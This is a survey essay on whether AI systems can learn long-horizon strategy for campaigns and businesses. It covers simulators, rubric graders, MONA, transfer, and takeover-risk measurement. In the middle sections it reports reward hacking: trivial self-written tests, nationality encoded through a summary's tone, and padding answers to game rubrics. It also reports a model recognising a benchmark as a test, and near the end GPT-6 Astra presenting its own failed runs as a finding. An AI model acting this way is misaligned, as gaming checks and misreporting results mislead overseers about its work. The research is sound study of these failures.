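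Chen and colleagues also point out that the language model playing the suppliers in *Vending-Bench* can reward unrealistic promises that a real supplier would ignore. A model trained there could learn to make such promises instead of finding better prices. *CEO-Bench* avoids this by using explicit rules for nearly everything that happens.

Models can also recognise a simulation. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2, and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recognised the test and remembered the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its low score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real vending machine, and so may another model's high score.

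### From the simulator to the real world

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a skill learned in simulation is used in the real world. For Stratego, the gap is close to zero because the simulator uses the same rules as a real match. For a business or an election, it depends on how well the simulator's builders understood what they were simulating.

Andon Labs has tested models with real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where each model thinks of a business, builds a website and looks for customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money, and together they made 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little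 on advertising.

These results show how a short deadline can reward doing nothing. Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 of the 12 sales but lost more than twice as much on average. The results don't measure the sim-to-real gap, because inventing a business is harder than stocking a vending machine and 77 hours is too short for most new firms to make a profit.

Real vending machines offer a closer comparison. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven of them in offices, run by AI agents that chose the stock, prices and suppliers. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), an AI-run shop set up with Anthropic lost money in its first phase, partly because customers talked it into discounts. It did better after the companies changed the model, its instructions, its tools and the division of work, but they made these changes together, so no one can say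 which helped. Andon Labs used what it learned from its real machines to add dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds to Vending-Bench 2. Such experience can correct a simulator, but gathering it takes as long as running the real business.

### Replay inside a mistaken simulator

Replay removes confounding only if the simulator models causes correctly. Suppose a developer builds an election simulator from the 1,000 imaginary campaigns but has no record of which ones were behind. In the simulator, attack advertising will hurt campaigns, although it helped every one of the original campaigns that used it. A model could train on a billion simulated elections from identical starting points and learn with near certainty that it should never attack.

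Random errors in a simulator also do more harm when a model compares more strategies. Suppose 100 strategies are equally good, and the simulator's estimate of each one's chance of winning has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the strategy that looks best will appear about 12.5 points better than it is. With 10,000 strategies, the overestimate is about 19 points. Running each simulation more times doesn't remove this error, because it comes from the simulator itself.

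Robotics engineers reduce this problem by varying the conditions they are unsure of. A simulated robot may practise with many levels of friction, so it learns movements that work with all of them. An election simulator could make attack advertising help in some runs and hurt in others, which would favour campaigns that test an advertisement before buying more. But builders can vary only the assumptions they know they have made. A simulator of Texas politics in 1948 might have varied the effect of speeches and newspaper endorsements but left out officials who added names to a polling list.

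SMB Bench shows how far simulated businesses are usually checked against real data. Bansal and colleagues based shoppers' demand on a public retail dataset, prices on US government reports, and the shelf life of produce on university guides. They also consulted wholesalers. But they set the rule for how customers react to short deliveries themselves, and this is the delayed effect that matters most to the test. They tested their trained model on a simulated business it hadn't seen, but that business followed the same rules, and they haven't tried the model in a real firm.

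A stronger test would train a model in one team's simulator and try it in another's. A model that had learned only the first team's assumptions should do worse when those assumptions change. *AutoVend* (2026), a simulator of vending operations, lists other simulators that cover online shops and a supermarket.

### Can language models stand in for voters?

Simulating voters with language models might avoid some of this work, because the models have already learned a lot about how people talk and behave. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions as that person. On a standard social survey, the model's answers matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

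A strategist needs to predict how people will respond to something new, as well as describe them accurately. Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could do this in 2024, using 70 survey experiments in which researchers had shown randomly chosen Americans different messages or situations. They asked GPT-4 to respond as a range of Americans would. The effects it predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. Because the experiments assigned people at random, the comparison tests whether the model can predict causal effects. A high correlation shows that the model mostly ranked the effects correctly, though it could still have got their sizes wrong.

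In a less encouraging study, also from 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions about political groups while posing as different kinds of Americans. Its average answers were close to those in a national election survey, but they varied too little, and the relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions were often wrong. A campaign relies on those relationships to decide which voters to approach. The same question also got different results three months later. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to repeat the checks for each one.

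All these tests concern what people say in a survey. Votes are harder to change, as the field experiments that Kalla and Broockman combined showed. A simulator whose voters changed their minds easily would teach a model to spend its money on persuasion. The developer could test for this by simulating those experiments, or the Michigan turnout letters, and comparing the simulated effects with the real ones. The simulator should reproduce the near-zero results as well as the large ones, and some of the experiments should be too recent for the language model to have read about them.

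Even a simulator that passed would be reliable only for single messages over a short period. A campaign lasts months, during which voters talk to one another, rivals respond and newspapers decide what to cover. Small errors in simulating each of these can add up. The developer could check the whole simulated campaign only against real campaigns, and there are few of those.

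## Can graders replace outcomes as the reward?

A developer with too few real campaigns to train on could reward plans based on a grader's scores instead of their results. A grader can score a plan within minutes and compare a thousand plans for the same situation, so the reward no longer depends on slow, rare outcomes that are partly due to luck. But the reward is then only as accurate as the grader's judgment of what would have worked.

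### What each kind of grader must know

The simplest method is to show experts two plans and ask which is better. Trainers usually collect many such choices, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. The experts don't have to know the best plan or explain their choices, but they must be right more often than not about which plan would work.

Experts often disagree about which proposal is better, even in their own field. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score proposals for experiments that nobody had run. At first, the researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs. When they were strongly confident in a preference afterwards, researchers outside the pair agreed with it 68% of the time. Agreement reached 77% on a final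 set of 92 comparisons, limited to proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

A rubric, or list of weighted criteria, lets a model do the grading. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

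score = (weight of good features present + weight of bad features avoided) / total weight

Suppose a rubric for campaign plans gives 2 points for meeting the filing deadline, 3 for saving money for a run-off and 5 for avoiding illegal donations. A plan that does everything except save for the run-off scores 7/10. The grading model only has to check whether a plan meets each condition, but whoever writes the rubric must know what makes a plan good.

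The wording of the criteria matters too. *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), Paper Instruments' report on training a model for office work, gives the example of a memo asking a board to approve a forecast. A criterion that requires the phrase "sole forecast basis" fails good memos that put it differently, while the criterion "provides a useful forecast update" passes memos that leave out half the decision. A better criterion requires the memo to separate what the board can approve now from what its lawyers must still clear.

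In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model write the rubrics from finished research papers. For each paper, it extracted the research goal and ten things a good plan for reaching that goal should include. The model in training received only the goal, while the grader, a frozen copy of the same model, also received the rubric. This gave the grader some of the benefit of hindsight without anyone having to run the new plans. A developer could try the same with histories of political campaigns, but a rubric drawn from a history of Johnson's 1948 race might require a helicopter because Johnson used one, whether or not it helped him win.

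Process supervision grades each step instead of the whole plan, so the grader must recognise a good step. That is easier in a proof, where a reader can check each line against the lines before it, than in a campaign, where the value of a step often depends on what comes later. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) shows the difficulty in a simple household task, heating a mug. A model grader scored opening the microwave at 0.18 when it was shown only the immediate result. The score rose to 0.66 when the grader was also shown the mug being heated, and to 0.76 when it was shown the full record.

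### Approving actions before their results are known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method in which an overseer does the looking ahead. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) reward an action differently:

ordinary RL: reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later, made without seeing the result. If a model proposes seeking a county boss's support, the overseer immediately judges how much that support is likely to be worth, and the election result does not affect the reward.

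In the strictest version, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally, so the overseer must know how to run the whole campaign. In a looser version, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be more useful, the overseer estimates how much the action will help if the model continues the task. The overseer could also consult a research team or a prediction market, but traders who noticed that a model was cheating might forecast that the cheating would work.

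MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. With ordinary RL, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on independent tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better, because the model's reward for writing tests no longer depended on the program's later score.

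In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then used the summaries to decide on the applications. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision. Ordinary RL taught the model to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and MONA didn't. But the cheating returned under MONA when the researchers based the approval reward on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary.

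An honest overseer in Texas in 1948 would have refused to approve adding names to the polling list, however many votes they brought. But MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and a model could still learn to make a bad action sound good to the overseer.

### How well do model graders agree with experts?

Model graders agree with experts about as much as experts agree with each other when the criteria are specific. In *PRBench* (2025), models and experts marked whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each criterion. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.59 between two experts and 0.60 between the better models and the experts. *Idea2Plan* (2025) found that model graders also did well at checking research plans against a rubric, although all of them were too lenient.

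Results are mixed for broader judgments. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, compared with 0.57 between the experts. The experts and the models agreed least on whether an idea was sound. On the harder comparisons in *TASTE*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and most models were near chance.

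Business ideas are closer to strategy. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses about 3,000 expert scores of some 300 product ideas. On a similar scale, the experts' agreement about competitive advantage was −0.08 for ideas in language technology and −0.02 in materials chemistry, no better than chance. They agreed more often about which ideas belonged in the better half. A model given only the rubric had near-zero agreement with the experts on many measures. It agreed more with a particular expert when it also saw how that expert had scored other ideas, which suggests that each expert applied a consistent standard but the standards differed. A developer would have to choose one standard without knowing which expert's preferred ideas would have made money.

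Graders' agreement about a written plan also doesn't show whether the model would carry it out. In the simulated wholesale business that Bansal and colleagues built, two leading models raised their orders in only eight of the 50 cases where their own notes called for restocking.

### What happens when a model trains against a grader?

Training on rubrics improves work that has no single right answer. Goel and colleagues had 25 experts compare research plans from before and after training, spending 45 minutes on each comparison. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan. They expected the trained model's plans to produce better results but found them less feasible, and nobody carried out the plans to check. Paper Instruments reports that its rubric training raised scores by an average of 4.1 points on six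 tests of office work, but the company is reporting on its own product.

The gains can be misleading. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions, some with a weak grader and others with a strong one, and checked the grades with a panel of three leading models. In medicine, all three panel models marked as unmet 39% of the criteria that the weak grader had newly marked as met. That share was 65% by the end of training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

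The strong grader didn't solve the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. Panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, so the model learned to write longer answers, which contained more false claims. A model trained this way to write campaign plans might cover every group of voters and every possible attack, when the campaign needs it to decide which ones to leave out.

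Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words for this reason. Even so, after about 120 rounds of training, the grader's scores kept rising while scores from a stronger model no longer kept pace, so the researchers used the version of the trained model from round 100.

### Research judgment, where results arrive within days

Research is the best-measured neighbour of strategy, because a researcher must decide what to try next but often learns within days whether it worked. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries them out. Each run has a budget of 40 hours on one processor. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 experts the same budget and coding agent, with at least two experts per problem, and used the best attempt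 on each problem as the standard:

compute multiplier = processor time the expert needed / processor time the model needed

The multiplier is the expert's time to reach a given score divided by the model's time to reach the same score, so if the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, it is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

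The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring processor time, has doubled only every 14.6 months. Models' speed at matching experts is therefore improving much faster than their ability to surpass them. Jaffe and Sherburn found no fundamentally new component in the 540 model solutions they classified, but they found none in the experts' solutions either.

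The models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

*TasteVal* shows that AI can have excellent judgment about what to try next when it gets regular feedback from real results. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that were easy to score, usually in under ten minutes. They also supplied the problems, so they didn't test whether AI can choose what to work on. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts it was compared with had seen their scores.

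A strategist who can't run experiments needs to predict results in advance, and models are improving at this more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation. If the current trend continues, the best models will have closed 90% of that gap by October 2030.

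Unlike *TasteVal*, *TASTE* tests judgment without any results to learn from. Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on it, though it roughly matched the best expert attempts on the four *TasteVal* problems. The comparison is rough, since *TASTE* measures agreement with researchers who may be wrong, and each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Still, it is a reason not to assume the three-month doubling holds for decisions whose results take years.

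### Does the grader set a ceiling?

The main objection to graders is that a model trained on a grader's scores can't become a better strategist than the grader. The usual reply is that judging a plan is easier than writing one, so a grader can recognise a good plan it could not have written.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested this on short stories in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. A model wrote several stories and chose the best by comparing them in pairs. A stronger model preferred the chosen stories to the first model's ordinary ones, and the advantage grew with the number of stories it could choose from. The researchers then trained the model with a frozen copy of itself as the grader, adding a new criterion every 100 rounds so that it couldn't keep exploiting the old ones. The model was still improving after 1,000 rounds, and people preferred its stories 70.5% of the time to those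 of the original model, which had served as its grader.

A model can become a more reliable judge than the grader that trains it. Suppose bold campaign plans are better than cautious ones, and a grader picks the better plan 60% of the time because it makes random mistakes. Over 1,000 comparisons it will favour the bold plan about 600 times, so training will almost always push the model towards bold plans. But if the grader consistently prefers cautious plans because they sound more professional, more comparisons will only strengthen the error. How good the model can become therefore depends more on the grader's consistent mistakes than on its average accuracy.

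Farquhar and colleagues prove a related result for MONA. Suppose the overseer knows, for each possible action, the chance that an expert who took over afterward would win. If the chance is 40% after option A and 45% after option B, the model learns to choose B. A model that chooses this way at every decision will do at least as well as the expert, and possibly better. But the proof assumes that the overseer already knows these chances, and no developer knows them for a campaign.

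Judging work is also easier than doing it mainly when the quality is visible in the work itself. A reader can see most of what makes a story good, but the quality of a campaign plan depends on how voters and rivals will respond. The experts in Hirota and colleagues' study could see the product ideas but couldn't agree on their competitive advantage. Since they agreed more about which ideas were in the better half, graders can probably teach a model to avoid poor plans before they can teach it to choose among good ones.

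Graders can judge better with hindsight, as the one that saw the mug being heated did. *HINT-SD* (2026) uses hindsight to choose which steps of a failed attempt to correct, and trains agents more efficiently than methods that give feedback on every step. After an election, a grader could see which allies had kept their promises and revise its grades for the decisions that relied on them. But relying on the result brings back the delay, the shortage of campaigns to train on, and the risk of rewarding luck or fraud.

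A grader without hindsight may reject a brilliant plan. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players, who understood how good it was only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably never have taught AlphaGo that move. AlphaGo could learn such moves by playing millions of games, but a political strategist can't get that much practice.

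## Can strategic skill come from other training or from experience on the job?

A developer who can't train a model on millions of political campaigns might teach it strategy indirectly. The model could practise on tasks with quick results and apply what it learned to tasks with slow ones, which researchers call transfer. Or it could start work with the skills it already has and learn on the job.

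### From short tasks to long ones

Years before the current wave of RL training, AI researcher Richard Ngo described how strategic skill could come from other training. He accepted that it would be very difficult to train systems by trial and error on real tasks with long feedback loops. He expected developers to teach systems to reason well on tasks with short feedback loops, and the systems to then apply that reasoning to tasks with long ones. People do something similar when they enter a new field and quickly pick up its concepts from instructions and comments.

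Ngo made this argument in an exchange with Paul Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. Christiano thought such transfer was plausible but called it a wide-open empirical question. He asked whether a system that predicts well 1, 10 and 100 minutes ahead would also predict well 1,000 minutes ahead. He also warned that models might learn to plan further ahead without acquiring better goals. By that reasoning, a model trained to raise a candidate's poll ratings over 100 days might learn to plan over 10,000 days but still pursue poll ratings.

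Language models start with an advantage because their training text includes histories of many campaigns, wars and negotiations. They might only need to learn how to apply these histories, and practice at coding could teach some of that. But the histories are confounded, and they rarely include what people said in private.

One reason to expect transfer is that many long tasks fail through an accumulation of small mistakes. If each step has the same independent chance of a fatal error, then:

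chance of finishing = (1 − error rate)^(number of steps)

With an error rate of 1% per step, a model finishes a 200-step task 13% of the time. If training on short tasks cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the model finishes that task 82% of the time, and it finishes a 2,000-step task as often as it used to finish a 200-step one.

However, a long project also involves decisions that never come up in a short one. A one-hour task cannot reward a favour that brings a benefit seven years later. A model could become extremely reliable at every step it had practised and still never learn to act for such distant benefits.

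### How well does short training carry over?

AI systems caught up with superforecasters partly because language models improved in general, which is some evidence for transfer. But transfer is uneven. Patel points out that GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything and can solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, yet it can't replace his video editor.

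Bansal and colleagues' simulated wholesale business provides a more direct test. After practising only the last weeks of a quarter, their model became more consistent over whole quarters too, but it still planned its orders poorly. The test used one fairly small model and 64 practice runs, so it shows only that part of what a long task requires can transfer without the rest.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel finds a hint of the same problem in a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei was explaining why models get worse when their context, the text they can work with at one time, is very long. He suggested that this may happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones. Patel takes this to mean that RL on short tasks doesn't necessarily prepare a model for long ones, but adds that he may be reading too much into it.

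He probably is, because a long context is different from a long horizon. Answering one question about a thousand-page report takes a long context but only one decision. The wholesale business task ran for 90 days but started each morning with a fresh context.

Researchers who train models tend to be more optimistic. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three of them what technical obstacle might prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, answered that models might excel at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but never generalise beyond it. Millidge thought this unlikely because RL already generalises in practice.

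Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, expects fairly good transfer if developers train models in a wide variety of environments with unusual objectives. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel asked how a developer would know that this had worked, since OpenAI had to try GPT-4.5 in practice to find out that it was disappointing, and nobody can test the next model on a trade negotiation in a container. Greenblatt replied that developers could keep some environments out of training to use as tests, and could try the model on strange real-world tasks for a few days. Success on those tasks would be encouraging, but a model that does well for days may still do badly over years, and Christiano called the step from days to years an open question.

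### Putting experience into the weights

The second approach needs less transfer. A model has to be competent enough to start work, and it learns the rest on the job. Patel argues in the June essay that the most valuable information appears only at this stage, when a developer can see what organisations want from a model and what mistakes it makes in their work. Patel estimates that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computing to serve users, and this work currently does little to improve the models.

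A model already learns quickly within a session. If a user explains how an office works, the model can apply the explanation without needing thousands of examples. But it loses what it learned when the session ends. Developers could make sessions last for months, but that would take a great deal of memory. Patel calculates that Meta's Llama 3 70B stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, so a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes. Newer designs compress this data, and Patel doesn't think memory is the fundamental obstacle.

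The alternative is to move the lessons into the model's weights. On-policy self-distillation does this with two copies of the same model. The teacher has the whole session in view, while the student has only the task. The student writes an answer, and for each word the training program compares the probabilities that the two copies gave it:

signal = log π(word | session, task, words so far) − log π(word | task, words so far)

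A positive signal raises the probability that the student writes that word, and a negative one lowers it. Suppose a model has spent a month on a campaign and found that a local pollster overstates the candidate's support by 5 points. When a new poll arrives, the teacher gives the word "subtract" a probability of 80% and the student gives it 10%, so training pushes the student strongly towards making the correction. Where the session makes no difference, the two copies agree and the weights stay the same.

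This method needs no final result, and it provides a signal at every word instead of one score for the whole attempt. It also avoids a problem with training a model simply to predict the session's transcript, which is that the model would mostly memorise incidental details. However, once the student makes a mistake, everything it writes afterwards builds on that mistake, so the teacher's feedback becomes less useful. Patel describes a possible remedy in which the teacher rewrites the answer from the error onwards.

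Self-distillation doesn't solve credit assignment, because it preserves whatever the model concluded from its experience, right or wrong. If a campaign attacks its opponent while far behind and loses, the model may conclude that attacks backfire. Distillation would then make this a lasting belief, which the model would take to its next client.

The method also doesn't help when a model ignores its own notes, as models often did in the wholesale business, because a teacher that doesn't act on its notes can't pass the right action on to a student.

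Repeated updates can also damage what the model already knew. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news article about Patel's September discussion, 张 reports a warning from Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the AI company Baseten. O'Neill said that models begin to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates, with both on-policy distillation and ordinary copying. RL preserves more because it changes the weights less, but for the same reason it can't add much new knowledge. Patel had hoped that self-distillation would also change the weights only slightly.

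Cursor guards against bad updates to its coding model by testing a new version every five hours and discarding it if it hasn't improved. This works because a coding benchmark can measure improvement within hours. Patel describes a model in late 2027 that works alongside someone for a week, gets a thumbs up or thumbs down, and distils what it learned if the verdict is good. A campaign manager could also give a verdict every week, but in July, months before the election, it would reflect how the campaign seemed to be going, so the model would be learning from the manager's impression rather than the election result.

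### Practising in a "dream"

Patel's more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulator of its own situation and trains in it. He compares this with EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games. After two hours each with an unfamiliar game, EfficientZero would probably beat a human beginner. For every step in the real game, it played dozens of simulated games, so it needed little real experience but a great deal of computing.

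A political adviser could do the same overnight. After a week with a campaign, it might build a simulator of the district, try a thousand schedules for the candidate and keep the habits that worked. The simulator could be wrong about causes, just as one built by people could, but each new week would test it. If the simulator predicted that a rally would bring in 200 volunteers and only 40 came, the adviser could correct it before the next night's practice.

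Playing Atari corrects a simulator's errors much more thoroughly than running a campaign does. The player can try any move and see the consequence within a fraction of a second. A campaign shows only the results of the actions taken, so the parts of the simulator that describe other strategies could stay wrong until the November election.

### What changes when one model advises thousands of campaigns?

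A human consultant may work on a few dozen campaigns in a lifetime, while a model could advise thousands at once and learn from all of them. The test of extra rallies needs about 3,120 contests, which would take about 190 years of Senate races. A model advising one candidate in each of 3,120 local races could finish it on a single election day.

These results wouldn't be independent, because a recession or an unpopular president affects many races at once. If any two results in the same year have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating how often the model's candidates win, N results are worth only:

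N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.05, 1,000 results are worth about 20 independent ones, and even a million are worth no more than that.

Correlation matters much less for comparing tactics. If the model chooses at random which candidates hold extra rallies, a national swing changes both groups' win rates by about the same amount and mostly cancels out when the model subtracts one rate from the other. Pooling therefore works far better for learning which tactics help than how good the model's advice is overall.

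Data from one year's races can't show whether a tactic will work in the next. Suppose rallies add 5 points on average, but their effect varies from one election to another with a standard deviation of 5 points. A million races on the same day would show the effect in that election almost exactly, but the estimate of the long-run average would still have a standard error of 5 points. After four elections, the standard error would fall to 2.5 points. The number of elections therefore limits how precisely the model can estimate the long-run average, however many candidates it advises.

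Pooling also changes the contests. If both candidates in a race follow the same model, one of them must lose, so the result is weak evidence of the quality of the advice. A tactic that helps when few campaigns use it may stop helping once they all do. The model would also have to keep varying its advice at random, and few candidates would agree to go without rallies for an experiment. Some clients would object if the model used their private polls to advise a rival.

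Patel sees a different limit. The online learning that companies have shipped so far works because every user needs the same thing, as with Cursor's autocomplete model. But much of what a strategist learns is specific to one organisation, such as who can be trusted and who has to approve a decision.

Pooling will therefore help most with county races, small businesses and ordinary lawsuits, which are numerous and fairly similar. It can't produce more presidential elections or wars. But it could make transfer easier, since a county race is much closer to a Senate race than a coding task is. Both races last for months, involve opponents who respond, and end in a vote. Patel expects learning on the job to spread in this way, with each round making a model good enough to start work on something slightly further from its original training.

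### Could automated research remove the obstacle?

By November, Patel was relying on a different route, expecting AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and then to make several years of progress in one. Training AI on research is easier than training it on strategy because research results are easier to check. A researcher can quickly measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game.

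Measures of learning speed matter most for strategy. They would give automated researchers rapid feedback on their work to improve sample efficiency, and a model that learned much more from each attempt could learn from fewer campaigns. Patel's forecast is therefore compatible with his claim in June that nobody can build a training environment for politics.

Good evidence supports the first part of the forecast. Patel cites the evaluation group METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of the company's use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures measure the speed of research but don't show whether it will produce strategic skill.

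Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that the hard part is defining measures that models can't game. Patel answered that better learning methods usually turn out to be general. Today's language models use the transformer, a design that researchers invented for translation and that later proved good at generating images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple code and are now useful in many fields. This is a fair answer about methods, but the transformer needed millions of images before it could generate them, and a better learning method would still need some experience of politics.

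In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts much of Patel's premise but rejects the conclusion. He expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI training within a few years, and thinks it plausible that some research on pretraining, the stage at which models learn to predict text, will be automated in two or three. He expects this to make experiments easier and models cheaper, but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, AI companies could automate much of their own work and still have models that learn too slowly for strategy.

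Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the feedback loop of AI research feeding on itself will be strong enough to cause an explosion in progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, this loop will produce about ten years of progress in six months. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such an explosion above 50% and expects limitations such as data inefficiency to "melt away" once it begins. Timothy Lee is sceptical for a different reason. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026), he argues that the sim-to-real gap will keep AI from massively disrupting most other professions in 2027 or 2028.

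Christiano is now much more confident than his earlier question to Ngo might suggest. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimates a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities so broad that people would have very little chance of competing with it. He also expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience. On that view, a system could enter politics with no practice and still improve faster than its opponents.

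Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, examined whether data shortages could stop an explosion in AI capabilities. For example, AI might need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such shortages would slow the process without stopping it. One reason for this optimism, given in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, is that people learn from far less data, so learning that way must be possible.

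That comparison is limited, because politicians learn from much more than election results. A more serious objection is that the relevant data doesn't exist for many skills. A model couldn't learn from unrecorded private negotiations, however sample-efficient it was, or discover that attack advertising helped from the totals alone in the 1,000 imaginary campaigns.

A deployed model could collect some of the missing data itself, by asking people what happened or by varying its tactics. If Christiano is right about how well such systems will learn, this might take a few campaigns instead of thousands, but the model would still have to wait for each campaign to end.

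## Would a lag in strategic judgment be visible, and what would it mean for takeover risk?

If AI systems still trail people at strategy after overtaking them at mathematics and engineering, governments will want to know how large the gap is and when it closes. Measuring the gap means testing strategic skill, and sparse, delayed and confounded feedback makes that skill harder to test as well as to train.

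Testing a system takes fewer results than training it, because the tester has only one question to answer. By the arithmetic used for campaign rallies, 30 contests in each group would be enough to detect an AI adviser that raised a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. A party could therefore recognise a vastly superhuman strategist after two rounds of Senate elections, but might never find out whether a system was slightly better or worse than a good consultant.

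AI companies also replace their models faster than such results arrive. Claude Fable 5.2 came out less than three weeks after Epoch AI published its tests of Fable 5.1. By the end of a two-year trial, hardly anyone would still be using the model it tested.

Most testing happens where scoring is easy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 AI benchmarks with the work of 923 occupations, and counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more test questions. Mercor sells evaluations, so it gains from pointing out gaps. By its count, the benchmarks cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 21 of 56 in management. Coverage of healthcare practitioners is even lower, at 12 of 89, so difficulty of scoring can't be the only reason for the gaps. The management figure is probably too high, though, because an occupation can count as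 covered when only one routine task is tested.

Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* discusses GDPval, OpenAI's test built from professionals' real tasks, and notes that experiments can be tightly controlled or realistic but are rarely both. Strategy is an extreme case, because researchers can rerun a simulated business only with invented customers, and they can't rerun a real election.

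### What have real-world tests found?

The best-known trial of AI business advice dates from 2023. Nicholas Otis and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave a randomly chosen group access to a GPT-4-based assistant over WhatsApp. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial gained just over 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly ended up about 8% worse off.

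The two kinds of owner asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they followed and how they carried them out. The trial therefore measured the owners' judgment along with the model's, as any test of an adviser must. It is also weak evidence about current models, which are far better than GPT-4.

Andon Labs' trial of 15 real businesses used current models and removed the human owner, but it lasted only 77 hours.

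Epoch AI has tried to automate its own work, which mostly takes hours or days but includes a good deal of judgment. In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its staff. They did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work.

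In one example, GPT-6 Astra gave other models too few tokens in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. The models doing the research could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

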